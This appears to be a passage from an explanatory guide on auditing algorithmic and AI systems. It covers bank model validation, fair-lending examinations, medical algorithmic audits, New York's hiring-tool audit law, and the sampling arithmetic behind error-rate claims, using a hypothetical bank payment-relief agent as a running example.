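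The blog post describes this as speculation, since the process is confidential. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved sharply, which is hard to explain by special treatment for the most powerful firms but could reflect general leniency. As with the avoidable deaths that Hogan and colleagues counted, the rate may have fallen because the work improved or because the reviewers changed. A regulator could find out which by having current inspectors re-examine some old files without knowing the original findings.

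### Validating a bank's models

Banks use statistical models to predict which borrowers will default, to set prices and to detect fraud. A faulty model can repeat a mistake in thousands of decisions, so US regulators advise banks to have models validated by people who can challenge the developers. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued the current advice, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), in April 2026, replacing the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7.

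The regulators describe validation in three parts. Validators check conceptual soundness by examining the model's design, including its assumptions, its data and its developers' judgements. In outcomes analysis, they compare the model's outputs with what happened. In ongoing monitoring, they check whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

Suppose a bank's conventional model predicted that 4% of a group of 5,000 loans, or 200, would default, and 290 did. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance would rarely move the total by more than about 30. But borrowers don't default independently. If a large local employer closed that year, the model may have been reasonable and the year unusual. If there was no such event, the developers may have left something important out of the model. The validator can use the calculation to see that the gap needs explaining,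 but she has to look into the loans to find the cause.

The regulators say that outcomes analysis, which compares a model's results with real outcomes, also helps to evaluate expert judgement when the model's design relies heavily on it. The same method works for loan officers who overrule a model. Suppose officers approved 400 applicants whom the model would have refused, and the model predicted that 48 would default. If only 24 did, the officers probably noticed something that the model missed. If 50 did, their judgement added nothing measurable, even if their notes were persuasive. Doctors who judge whether a death was preventable can't be checked this way. The bank's check is also incomplete, because the bank can't see whether applicants rejected by both the model and the officers would have repaid.

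Validators also need to provide what the regulators call "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by objective experts who assess a model's risk and bring about appropriate changes. This takes the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed. A junior analyst who correctly finds a flaw isn't providing effective challenge if the head of lending can ignore it, and neither is a senior manager who can order changes but doesn't understand the statistics. The bank's internal auditors check whether the validation was rigorous and whether people followed the bank's policies, but they generally don't validate the models again.

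How much scrutiny a bank should give a model depends on the model's materiality, which in this guidance combines how much business depends on the model with what the bank uses it for. A model that sets the bank's reserves deserves more scrutiny than one that forecasts branch visits. Even an accurate model can be risky if staff use it for something its developers never intended.

The guidance is advisory and mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

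### What the guidance leaves out

SR 26-2 does not apply to generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) or to AI agents. The regulators explain in a footnote that these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank should instead use its own risk management and governance practices to decide what controls such systems need. So the guidance would cover the bank's default model but not its payment-relief agent, even if both affected the same borrowers.

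The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote in *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin published the same day, that the regulators planned to ask for public comment "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including agents. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that they had done so. Meanwhile, banks were relying on their existing risk-management frameworks, as the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman acknowledged in a May speech reported by Quartz (2026).

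The OCC partly filled the gap in November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence, and the framework mainly covers generative AI and agents. The OCC suggests that controls should depend more on what could go wrong and how much authority the system has than on how advanced it is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

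The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), notes that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. Examiners may still draw on the principles for conventional models, but a bank may need to adapt its checks to systems that give different answers to the same input or that a supplier keeps updating. Morrison Foerster adds that monitoring may need to cover not only average performance but also rare events that could cause serious harm. An agent that handles 40,000 requests well on average could still do a lot of damage in a few dozen of them.

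### The fair-lending examination

US law forbids lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, age or marital status. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers credit in general, and the Fair Housing Act covers home loans. Bank examiners check for discrimination by using statistics and reading individual files, following a procedure that federal agencies set out jointly in 2009.

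The examiner first looks for risk factors, such as large differences in refusal rates between groups, vague lending criteria, complaints, and frequent exceptions to the bank's policy with no recorded reason. Discretion matters because an officer who can waive a rule may do so more readily for some customers than for others. A difference in refusal rates helps the examiner decide where to look, but it doesn't prove discrimination, since the groups may differ in income or debt.

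She then narrows the examination to a particular product, office, period and pair of groups. In this invented case, she compares one office's 2025 decisions on home-improvement loans for Hispanic and non-Hispanic white applicants. The office refused 100 of 400 Hispanic applicants (25%) and 240 of 1,600 white applicants (15%).

With this many applications, she can use a statistical model to compare applicants with similar finances. The usual choice is a logistic regression:

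log(odds of refusal) = a + b₁ × credit score + b₂ × debt-to-income ratio + … + g × group

The odds of refusal are the chance of refusal divided by the chance of approval. The group variable is 1 for Hispanic applicants and 0 for white applicants, so g measures the difference that remains after adjusting for the other factors in the model. Suppose g is 0.405, which multiplies the odds of refusal by about 1.5 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.0). A white applicant with a 15% chance of refusal has odds of 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or 0.176. A Hispanic applicant with the same recorded finances has odds of 0.265, or a 21% chance of refusal. The financial factors in the model therefore explain roughly four points of the ten-point gap and leave about six unexplained.

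If there are too few applications for a reliable model, or if the examiner wants to know what explains the model's result, she compares files side by side. She concentrates on marginal applicants, who were neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified, because officers have the most discretion over them. She takes the best-qualified Hispanic applicants the office refused and looks for white applicants it approved with similar or weaker finances.

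Suppose the bank limits debt payments to 40% of income, and the office refused a Hispanic applicant at 41% but approved a white applicant at 43%. The white applicant's file notes regular overtime and includes payslips that the officer requested. The Hispanic applicant's file contains no such request. The examiner can now ask whether officers help white applicants strengthen weak applications without giving Hispanic applicants the same help. She could not have formed such a specific question from the regression.

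The bank might then explain that the white applicant had substantial savings. The examiner checks whether the officer recorded that reason at the time, whether the bank's policy allows it, and whether the office refused Hispanic applicants with similar savings. She won't accept the explanation if it conflicts with many other files.

Finally, she has to use her own judgement, because no score can determine whether the evidence as a whole points to discrimination, to inconsistent but innocent decisions, or to a legitimate factor that she hadn't considered. If a bank regulator has reason to believe that a lender has engaged in a pattern or practice of discrimination under the 1974 act, it must refer the case to the Justice Department.

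### Objections to regression and to file review

Banks usually object that a regression leaves out a relevant factor. If loan officers legitimately consider how long applicants have been in their jobs but the data don't include it, the model may attribute the effect of job history to ethnicity. The examiner can respond by collecting the missing information from a sample of files, but a bank can nearly always name another factor.

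Adding more factors can also hide discrimination. Suppose officers grade each applicant's "character" and give Hispanic applicants lower grades than they deserve. If the examiner includes the grade in the regression, the unexplained gap shrinks or disappears, because the model treats the biased grade as a legitimate difference. To decide which factors belong in the model, she has to learn how the bank makes decisions, and she can't learn that from the data.

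A regression also estimates an average effect, so if one officer favours white applicants and another favours Hispanic applicants, the two effects may cancel out. With few applications, the estimate may be too uncertain to show even a serious problem. An examiner who tests enough products, offices and groups will eventually find a gap by chance.

File review avoids some of these difficulties because the examiner can see the overtime payslips or read the officer's reasons. But she chooses which files to compare and which differences count, and another examiner might choose differently. She also knows which group each applicant belongs to and is looking for unequal treatment, so she may read an ambiguous note as a sign of it.

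Damaging pairs are also easy to find. If she compares 60 refused Hispanic applicants with 200 approved white applicants, she has 12,000 possible pairs. Officers who are merely inconsistent will have approved some weaker applicants and refused some stronger ones, so a few striking pairs are almost inevitable. To guard against this, she can also look for refused white applicants who were stronger than approved Hispanic applicants. If these pairs are just as common, after allowing for the number of applicants in each group, inconsistency is the more likely explanation.

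The methods work better together. In the invented case, the regression shows that the gap is probably too large to be chance, and the files suggest how it arose. Neither would have been as convincing alone, because the bank could have attributed the regression result to a missing factor and called the overtime case an isolated mistake. Agencies and campaigners can also send matched testers, who pose as borrowers with the same finances and differ only in the characteristic being tested.

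### The legal position on disparate impact

The examiner's conclusion also depends on what the law counts as discrimination. Disparate treatment, which remains illegal, means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, as the office may have done with overtime. Disparate impact doesn't require intent. It occurs when a lender applies the same rule to everyone but the rule disadvantages one group, and the lender either can't justify the rule or could meet the same need in a less harmful way.

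The federal position on disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act changed in 2026. The act's regulations had referred to an "effects test" since 1977, according to the consumer group NCLC (2026). On 22 April the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes those regulations, published a rule that removed the reference. The bureau now argues that the act never allowed disparate-impact claims, a position it had not taken before, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, with effect from 21 July. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

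KPMG (2026) notes that the change leaves the Fair Housing Act and state disparate-impact laws as they were, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards decisions based on race (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

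The courts may also reject the CFPB's reading. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the question unclear in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the rule in federal court on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). It was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

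An auditor could therefore reach different conclusions from the same evidence, depending on which law she applies. Suppose the payment-relief bank were American, and its agent applied the twelve-month income test to everyone but, as a result, refused women returning from maternity leave more often than other borrowers in the same difficulty. Under the CFPB's new rule, this disparity alone would not be a violation, but for home loans the bank might have to justify the test under the Fair Housing Act.

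## Setting the scope, the criteria and the protocol

When the same evidence can support different conclusions under different standards, an auditor who waits for the results before choosing her standard can reach almost any conclusion she likes. She has to decide what she will examine, how she will examine it and what standard she will apply before she sees the results. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker et al., 2022) describes a procedure for doing this with AI systems in hospitals, and most of it would also suit an AI agent in a bank.

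### The five stages of a medical algorithmic audit

Liu and colleagues adapted a framework that Raji and colleagues had published in 2020 for companies auditing their own AI. They kept the five stages (scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection), the written records at each stage and an engineering method for anticipating failures. Raji and colleagues wanted to check whether developers had followed their organisation's principles, so their scoping stage includes an ethics review and a social impact assessment. Liu and colleagues replaced these with statements of what the system is for, reasoning that medical AI projects already share the aim of improving health care. They also added more ways of finding errors, and actions for hospitals, which can't alter a model but can change how they use it.

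During scoping, the auditor records the system's intended use and intended impact. For software that detects hip fractures, the intended use is to find fractures on x-rays so that the hospital can admit the patient under its orthopaedic team. The intended impact is quicker surgery and less unnecessary imaging. The auditor also names any outcome that should never happen, such as surgery on the wrong limb. The bank's payment-relief agent is intended to handle requests from existing borrowers. If staff have started using it to screen new loan applications, she needs to know before she designs any tests.

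Mapping means following a case through the system and the work around it. At the bank, the auditor would trace a request from the borrower's message through the account queries to the decision letter. She would also check whether an officer reads refusals before they go out, since an officer might catch errors.

The auditor then collects documents, including the model version, descriptions of the data and earlier evaluations. Developers rarely let auditors see a model's code, but Liu and colleagues think that submitting new cases and seeing the outputs gives most of the same benefit. Liu and colleagues also count a correct output as an error if it clearly comes from a flawed process, because the same flaw is likely to produce wrong outputs later. An auditor of an agent therefore needs the traces as well.

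In the testing stage, the auditor first reads all the known errors and looks for what they have in common. She also compares how well the system performs on different groups of cases. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model for detecting collapsed lungs, which had learned to recognise chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. Its AUC, a measure of accuracy where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, was 0.94 on x-rays with a drain and 0.77 on those without, which come from the patients who still need a diagnosis. Finally, the auditor can alter the inputs to see what misleads the system.

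Reflection is the stage at which people decide what to do about the results. A developer can retrain the model. A hospital can have staff check the model's outputs, stop using it for certain patients or withdraw it, although excluding some patients may leave them with worse care than everyone else. Liu and colleagues also suggest agreeing in advance on "hard stop" thresholds for performance, below which the hospital immediately takes the system out of use.

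### Ranking what could go wrong

The engineering method is called failure modes and effects analysis. A failure mode is a tendency to go wrong under particular conditions. For each step on the map, the auditor asks how it could fail and what would happen if it did. She scores each failure on how severe it is, how often it is likely to occur and how well existing checks would detect it in time. She then combines the scores, usually by multiplying them, into a risk priority number.

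Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, used this method on software that detects hip fractures. They scored severity from 1 (no injury and no action needed) to 4 (possible injury or death, and extreme loss of trust). They scored occurrence from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). They left out a detection score because staff couldn't easily have detected most of the failures, so the scores would have been nearly identical.

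The bank's auditor could use the same scales, with 2 for a failure that happens about once a month and 3 for one that happens about once a week. These scores are invented:

| Possible failure of the payment-relief agent | Severity | Occurrence | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a sign that a borrower needs urgent help | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Lets an irrelevant detail affect the decision | 3 | 3 | 9 |
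| Refuses without checking the borrower's other accounts | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Promises a payment pause but doesn't record it | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Gets the borrower's title wrong | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The last two failures have the same number, but one is clearly more dangerous, because a borrower who relies on a pause that doesn't exist could end up in default. The scales also compress large differences. An event that happens three times a day is more than 500 times as frequent as one that happens once in six months, yet its occurrence score is only four times as high.

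The number can't measure safety, partly for this reason and partly because the scores are subjective and the list contains only failures that someone thought of. Liu and colleagues advise against setting a threshold for an acceptable number. The auditor can use the ranking to decide what to test first and as a comparison for the next audit, but she shouldn't follow it mechanically. For example, she would be wise to test the missing payment pause early, despite its low number.

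### The hip-fracture audit

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained their model on 45,786 hip x-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. For the main test, they randomly chose 200 x-rays with fractures and 200 without from other patients at the same hospital, and five radiologists read the same images. The model's AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for the radiologists. The size of this advantage depended on the scoring, which gave radiologists credit for a fracture only if they called it definite. When "likely fracture" also counted, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985, though Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that this scoring doesn't reflect clinical practice.

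The model gives each x-ray a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers had set 0.62 as the threshold for reporting a fracture. At that threshold, it found 191 of the 200 fractures, a sensitivity of 95.5%, and wrongly flagged one healthy hip. The researchers then tested it on 81 x-rays from Stanford University's hospital in California. The AUC was still 0.980, but sensitivity at the same threshold fell to 75%, with the model missing 10 of 40 fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues concluded that this drop in sensitivity would make the model unusable there.

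AUC depends only on whether fractures score higher than healthy hips, so it can stay high while sensitivity falls sharply. If every fracture at a new hospital scored 0.5 and every healthy hip scored 0.1, the AUC would be a perfect 1, but a threshold of 0.62 would miss every fracture.

The researchers had planned to look for a better threshold if this happened. At a threshold of 0.0001, sensitivity rose to about 97%, with false alarms on about 12% of healthy hips. They reported this result separately because they had chosen the threshold after seeing the data. A hospital would need to test the threshold on new x-rays before relying on it.

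Case review uncovered different problems. A radiologist examined all ten errors from the main test and noticed that several involved abnormal bones. The team then rechecked the 400 images and found six hips with Paget's disease, which distorts bone, or severe deformities. The model had got three of the six wrong, compared with seven of the other 394, or 1.8%. Six cases are too few for a reliable rate (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 88%), but the errors justify testing more hips like these. There had been nothing unusual in the results for the groups chosen in advance, such as those based on age, sex and type of fracture.

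The model also missed a badly displaced fracture that a doctor would have found obvious. One such error in 400 barely affects the accuracy figures, but it would matter to a hospital deciding whether the model can work unsupervised.

Oakden-Rayner had helped develop the model, co-written the audit procedure and carried out the audit, so it wasn't independent. The team did publish results that were bad for its own product, and another hospital could repeat the test with its own x-rays.

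### Where criteria come from

The hip-fracture audit doesn't specify how many missed fractures a hospital should accept. Hospitals can draw on medicine's shared aims to decide. But the bank and its borrowers want different things, so the bank's auditor can't skip the ethical part of scoping as easily as Liu and colleagues did.

An auditor could take her criteria from a law. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor compares a system with published criteria that are specific enough for evidence to show whether the system meets them. Lam and colleagues wrote a set for New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Under the law, an audit need only report statistics on how the tool treats different groups. Their criteria also require a named party responsible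 for the risk of bias, evidence that this party does its job, and a risk assessment.

Statistics alone may not be enough to audit a tool that ranks job candidates. Suppose recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results. An auditor who counted everyone on the list as selected could find no difference between groups, even if one group nearly always appeared on page four. The risk assessment should reveal how recruiters use the list, and the auditor can then count appearances on the first page instead.

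A second approach starts with the people a system might harm. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, Cathy O'Neil and colleagues recommend that experts and people affected by the system discuss, without technical language, who could be hurt and how. They use an ethical matrix, adapted from the work of the bioethicist Ben Mepham. Each row is a group of people, each column is a concern, and the participants mark the cells where the harm could be serious. For the bank, the rows might include borrowers, their families and hardship officers, and the columns might include wrongful refusal, delay and loss of privacy. A debt adviser might point out that a three-week delay is as bad as a refusal for someone whose rent is due on Friday, a harm that the law and the bank's policy may not cover.

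In Z-Inspection, which Roberto Zicari and colleagues published in 2021, a team from several disciplines first checks its members for conflicts of interest and agrees on the limits of the inspection. It then works through realistic scenarios of how people will use the system, identifies ethical tensions and relates them to the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI. Finally, it recommends ways to resolve the tensions. One team used the method to inspect software that monitors emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest. Making such software more sensitive catches more cardiac arrests but also sends out more ambulances needlessly, and no technical test can determine the right balance.

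Legal criteria are easier to verify and to compare between companies, but they cover only what legislators thought of and could agree on. The matrix and Z-Inspection can reveal neglected harms, but another group of participants might have different concerns, and neither method sets a maximum error rate for a concern. The bank's auditor could use a matrix to find out what matters and then write criteria as specific as those of Lam and colleagues.

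### What happened under New York's hiring law

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first of its kind in the United States, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). Employers that use an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest rate to get an "impact ratio". If the tool selects 60 of 200 men (30%) and 45 of 200 women (22.5%), the women's impact ratio is 0.75.

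Under a common rule of thumb in US employment, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.2, has met the law's audit requirement and can keep using the tool.

When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this can miss differences elsewhere in the range. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if men hold all of the top 100 scores and the employer interviews only those 100 candidates, it will interview no women.

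The law also leaves much of the audit's scope to employers and auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer can therefore conclude that its tool is exempt because recruiters give other factors equal weight.

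Employers published only nineteen audits in the first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, although more than 98% use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. This doesn't prove that the other companies broke the law, because the law may not cover some of that software, and outsiders can't tell which.

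Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, and 83% lacked the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. Of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check, 70% might be below 0.8 if these applicants all belonged to a single group, and 28% might be under the milder assumption that they resembled the others. An employer can also rely on data pooled from several companies, which may include little or nothing about its own hiring. Where real data were scarce, the law allowed test data, and one audit used scores from a random number generator, which cannot show how the tool treats real applicants.

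DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of the law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". City officials had found one problem in 32 published audits, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the right department. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote in 2025.

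That may be changing. The city department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it now has a new commissioner, more money and a research division. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), published by the law firm WilmerHale in November, advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

### The charge that companies choose criteria they can pass

Companies have even more freedom when no law applies. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that an audit with weak or unclear standards can excuse the harms it was meant to prevent. It cites, for example, a privacy assessment that Google submitted to a US regulator. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals, and this one suggested perfect compliance at a time when several courts had ruled against Google's services.

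Companies can also choose their auditors, so a strict firm may lose clients to a lenient one. Lam and colleagues work for BABL AI, a firm that audits hiring tools, and they acknowledge that little prevents auditors from winning business by making their audits easy to pass.

The German Marshall Fund proposes clear, shared standards as the remedy, which would also make audits comparable. New York's experience suggests that such standards are necessary but not enough. Employers there couldn't change the formula, but they could decide whether the law covered them and which data went into the calculation.

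Another reply is that an imperfect audit can still be useful. In *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander (2023) observed AstraZeneca, which funded his research, for a year as it prepared for and went through its 2021 audit. He accepts that such audits can create a false sense of security, but concludes that well-designed ones help organisations find and reduce some ethical risks. This modest conclusion doesn't contradict the charge, since a company can learn from an audit that gives the public very little information.

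Companies don't always get a flattering result from the audits they commission. Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and the auditors' final report in 2020 described some of the company's decisions as "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook replied that it would not make every change they called for. The auditors were independent and blunt, but nobody had agreed beforehand what Facebook would have to do if the findings were bad.

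Outsiders can also help write the criteria. Züger, State and Winter (2026) developed those in *Impact Matters! An Audit Method to Evaluate AI Projects* with non-governmental organisations and a council of people from different sectors. Their questions include why a project needs AI at all and why it is better than the alternatives, which a company choosing its own criteria might prefer to avoid. Their method doesn't check legal compliance, so it would supplement a legal audit.

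None of these replies fully answers the charge, but an auditor can make the charge much harder to sustain by publishing the criteria, the reasons for them and the consequences of failure before testing begins.

### What to fix in advance and what may change

Like the protocol of a clinical trial, an audit protocol should fix the following before the first test:

- the version of the model, its instructions, its tools and the data it can reach
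- the intended use, and any uses the audit doesn't cover
- each criterion and its tolerance, which is the largest error rate or difference the auditor will accept
- what counts as an error or an adequate check, and who decides
- how the auditor will choose cases, how many she will test and how often she will run each one
- which groups of cases she will compare and which details she will vary
- how she will treat failed runs, missing records and disagreements between reviewers
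- whether a tolerance applies to the rate in the sample or to the upper end of its confidence interval
- what the company will do if the system fails.

The result of an audit can depend on whether the auditor compares the sample rate or the confidence interval with the limit. If she finds three serious errors in 400 cases, the rate is 0.75%, which appears to meet a limit of 1%. But the 95% confidence interval extends to about 2.2%, so the agent's true rate could be more than twice the limit. She has to decide which measure to use when she sets the number of cases.

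The auditor may make some changes if she records what she changed, when and why, and whether she had already seen results that the change could affect. She may add a group of cases that she notices when examining the errors, as the radiologist did with abnormal bones, but she should report it separately as something to confirm with new cases. She may clarify the reviewers' guidance if two of them read a sentence differently, as long as they recheck the cases they have already judged. She may also replace a case whose file is corrupted.

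She shouldn't raise a tolerance after the agent has exceeded it. If the bank thinks the original limit was unreasonable, it can say so next to the failed result and propose a different limit for the next audit. She also shouldn't combine results from before and after the supplier replaces the model, because the total would describe neither version.

### Criteria for the bank's agent

The bank's auditor draws up an ethical matrix with hardship officers, a debt charity and several borrowers. She and the bank then agree on three criteria:

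- The agent makes serious errors in under 1% of cases. A serious error is a wrongful refusal, a wrongful grant or a missed referral that could cause a borrower lasting harm.
- Changing an irrelevant detail, such as the borrower's name, shifts the refusal rate by no more than 2 percentage points.
- Checking is inadequate in no more than 10% of traces, meaning that the agent skipped a check the case needed or did it too poorly to rely on.

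The first limit would still allow nearly 400 serious errors a year among 40,000 requests, and the charity would like fewer. The bank replies that its own officers make mistakes too, but it has never measured how many. Liu and colleagues note a similar gap in hospitals, which rarely monitor how accurately their staff perform specific tasks. The auditor accepts 1% for this audit and recommends that the bank test its officers on the same kind of cases before the next audit.

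For the second criterion, the ideal shift is zero, but the agent sometimes gives different answers to identical requests, so it would show small differences by chance even if it were fair. The third limit is looser because a missing check often makes no difference to the decision. A 10% rate could still be material if nearly all the missing checks came before refusals.

The auditor also has to decide what "wrongful" means. Under the bank's twelve-month income test, it was correct to refuse the woman whose hours had just been cut. The auditor judges errors against the policy as written, since the agent has to follow it. She also asks the reviewers to list every case where the policy itself seems to cause harm, and she will report these separately. Without that list, the agent could meet all three criteria while refusing almost everyone whose income had recently fallen, and the audit would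 not show it.

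## Choosing which cases to test

The bank's agent handles 40,000 requests a year, and the auditor has time to examine a few hundred closely. What she can conclude depends on how many she picks and how.

### Random and targeted selection

Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, an auditor can test every item, pick specific items or draw a sample to represent the rest. Testing everything is practical when software can do the work. A script could search all 40,000 traces for refusals made without querying the borrower's other accounts, but it couldn't determine whether a refusal was wrongful.

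Picking specific items is the best way to find errors that the auditor already suspects. Suppose 200 of the year's requests mention a recent hospital stay. A random sample of 299 would probably contain only one or two of them, so an auditor worried about these borrowers should look for them deliberately. If she tests 60 of the 200 and the agent mishandled 12, she has found a serious problem. But she has learned nothing about the other 39,800 requests, and the PCAOB doesn't let auditors project results from selected items to the whole population.

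To estimate a rate for all requests, an auditor needs to choose cases at random, not on a hunch. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compares ways of choosing a fifth of a benchmark's tasks to estimate an agent's success rate on all of them. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, random selection had a median error of 3.3 percentage points. A method that selected tasks by difficulty, as judged by an AI model, was off by 25.8 points.

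Auditors sometimes select items "haphazardly", meaning without a system but also without random numbers. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) found that five of the six large audit firms it surveyed allowed this. But a spreadsheet can draw a random sample in seconds, and people struggle to pick without bias. Someone scrolling through borrowers' messages, for example, may well skip the long ones.

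The auditor can also select randomly within groups. Suppose joint borrowers send 20% of requests and she wants to know more about them, so she draws 150 of their requests at random and 150 from everyone else. She finds three errors among the joint borrowers (2%) and none among the others. Because joint borrowers make up half her sample but only a fifth of all requests, she should weight each group's error rate by its share of requests. This gives an overall rate of 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0%, or 0.4%, compared with 1% (three in 300) without weighting.

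A sample can represent only the list it came from. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, points out that an auditor can't find bills missing from a company's accounts by sampling the bills already recorded. If some borrowers give up before the agent logs a request, the bank's auditor will have to start from the incoming messages to find them.

### How many cases support "under 1%"

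The bank's first criterion is that the agent makes serious errors in under 1% of cases. Suppose its true rate is exactly 1%. Each randomly chosen case then has a 99% chance of being clean, and the chance that n cases are all clean is 0.99ⁿ. The auditor wants this chance to be no more than 5%, so that an agent this bad would rarely pass. Solving 0.99ⁿ = 0.05 gives:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1

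She therefore needs 299 cases. If the agent makes no errors on them, she can state with 95% confidence that its error rate is under 1%. The 95% means that the test would wrongly pass an agent with a 1% error rate at most one time in twenty, not that this agent has a 95% chance of meeting the limit.

The same formula gives the highest error rate consistent with finding no errors. For more than about 30 cases, 3 divided by the number of cases is a good approximation.

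| Cases tested, all clean | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the formula to a rule that gives an agent more autonomy after ten clean approvals. An agent that meets this rule could still fail one time in four. Even at a failure rate of 0.5%, an agent that took 1,000 unattended actions would have a 99.3% chance of failing at least once. The ten approvals also come from a period when people were reviewing the agent's work, but the operator needs to know how often it will fail without review.

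The same arithmetic applies when developers test models with harmful prompts. If a model produces harmful output once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 73% chance of producing none on a set of 313 prompts, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). It would take almost 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%.

In the bank's audit, one serious error turns up in the 299 cases. The best estimate of the rate is 1 ÷ 299, or 0.33%. For the upper limit, the auditor looks for the rate p at which she would see no more than one error only 5% of the time:

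(1 − p)²⁹⁹ + 299 × p × (1 − p)²⁹⁸ = 0.05

The answer is about 1.6%, so she can't claim that the rate is under 1%, but she hasn't shown that it is over 1% either. To allow for one error, she would have needed to plan for 473 cases, the smallest number at which an agent with a 1% rate has no more than a 5% chance of making zero or one errors.

The smaller test takes less work but is more likely to fail a good agent. An agent with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the bank's limit, would fail the 299-case test about 26% of the time and the 473-case test about 8% of the time.

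If the auditor adds 174 cases after finding the error and passes the agent if they are all clean, an agent with a 1% error rate gets two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Two of the firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed allow auditors to double the sample after an error and accept the result if they find no more. With 299 cases, doubling would raise the chance only to about 5.7%, because the second batch is larger and so less likely to be free of errors. Another firm generally doesn't extend its samples, because it expects to find more errors. An auditor can extend the sample if she specifies this in the protocol and accounts for the extra chance of passing. The bank's auditor did not, so she reports 1.6%.

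The number of requests the bank receives has almost no effect on how many cases she needs to test. Each case she draws has about a 1% chance of containing an error, whether it comes from 40,000 requests or 4 million. For 40,000 requests, an exact calculation gives 297 cases instead of 299. The number falls noticeably only when the sample is a large share of the total (a bank with 1,000 requests would need 258). Small companies therefore have to test nearly as many cases as large ones to support the same claim.

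### Why a statistical sample still needs judgement

AS 2315 lets auditors choose their samples with or without statistical methods, and requires professional judgement either way. The formula that gives 299 cases takes the 1% limit and the 95% level of confidence as inputs, so the auditor has to judge whether they are right. The firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues typically planned for no errors when testing a company's controls, but they accepted different error rates and levels of confidence. Their samples would therefore range from 22 items (a 10% limit with 90% confidence) to 59 (a 5% limit with 95% confidence).

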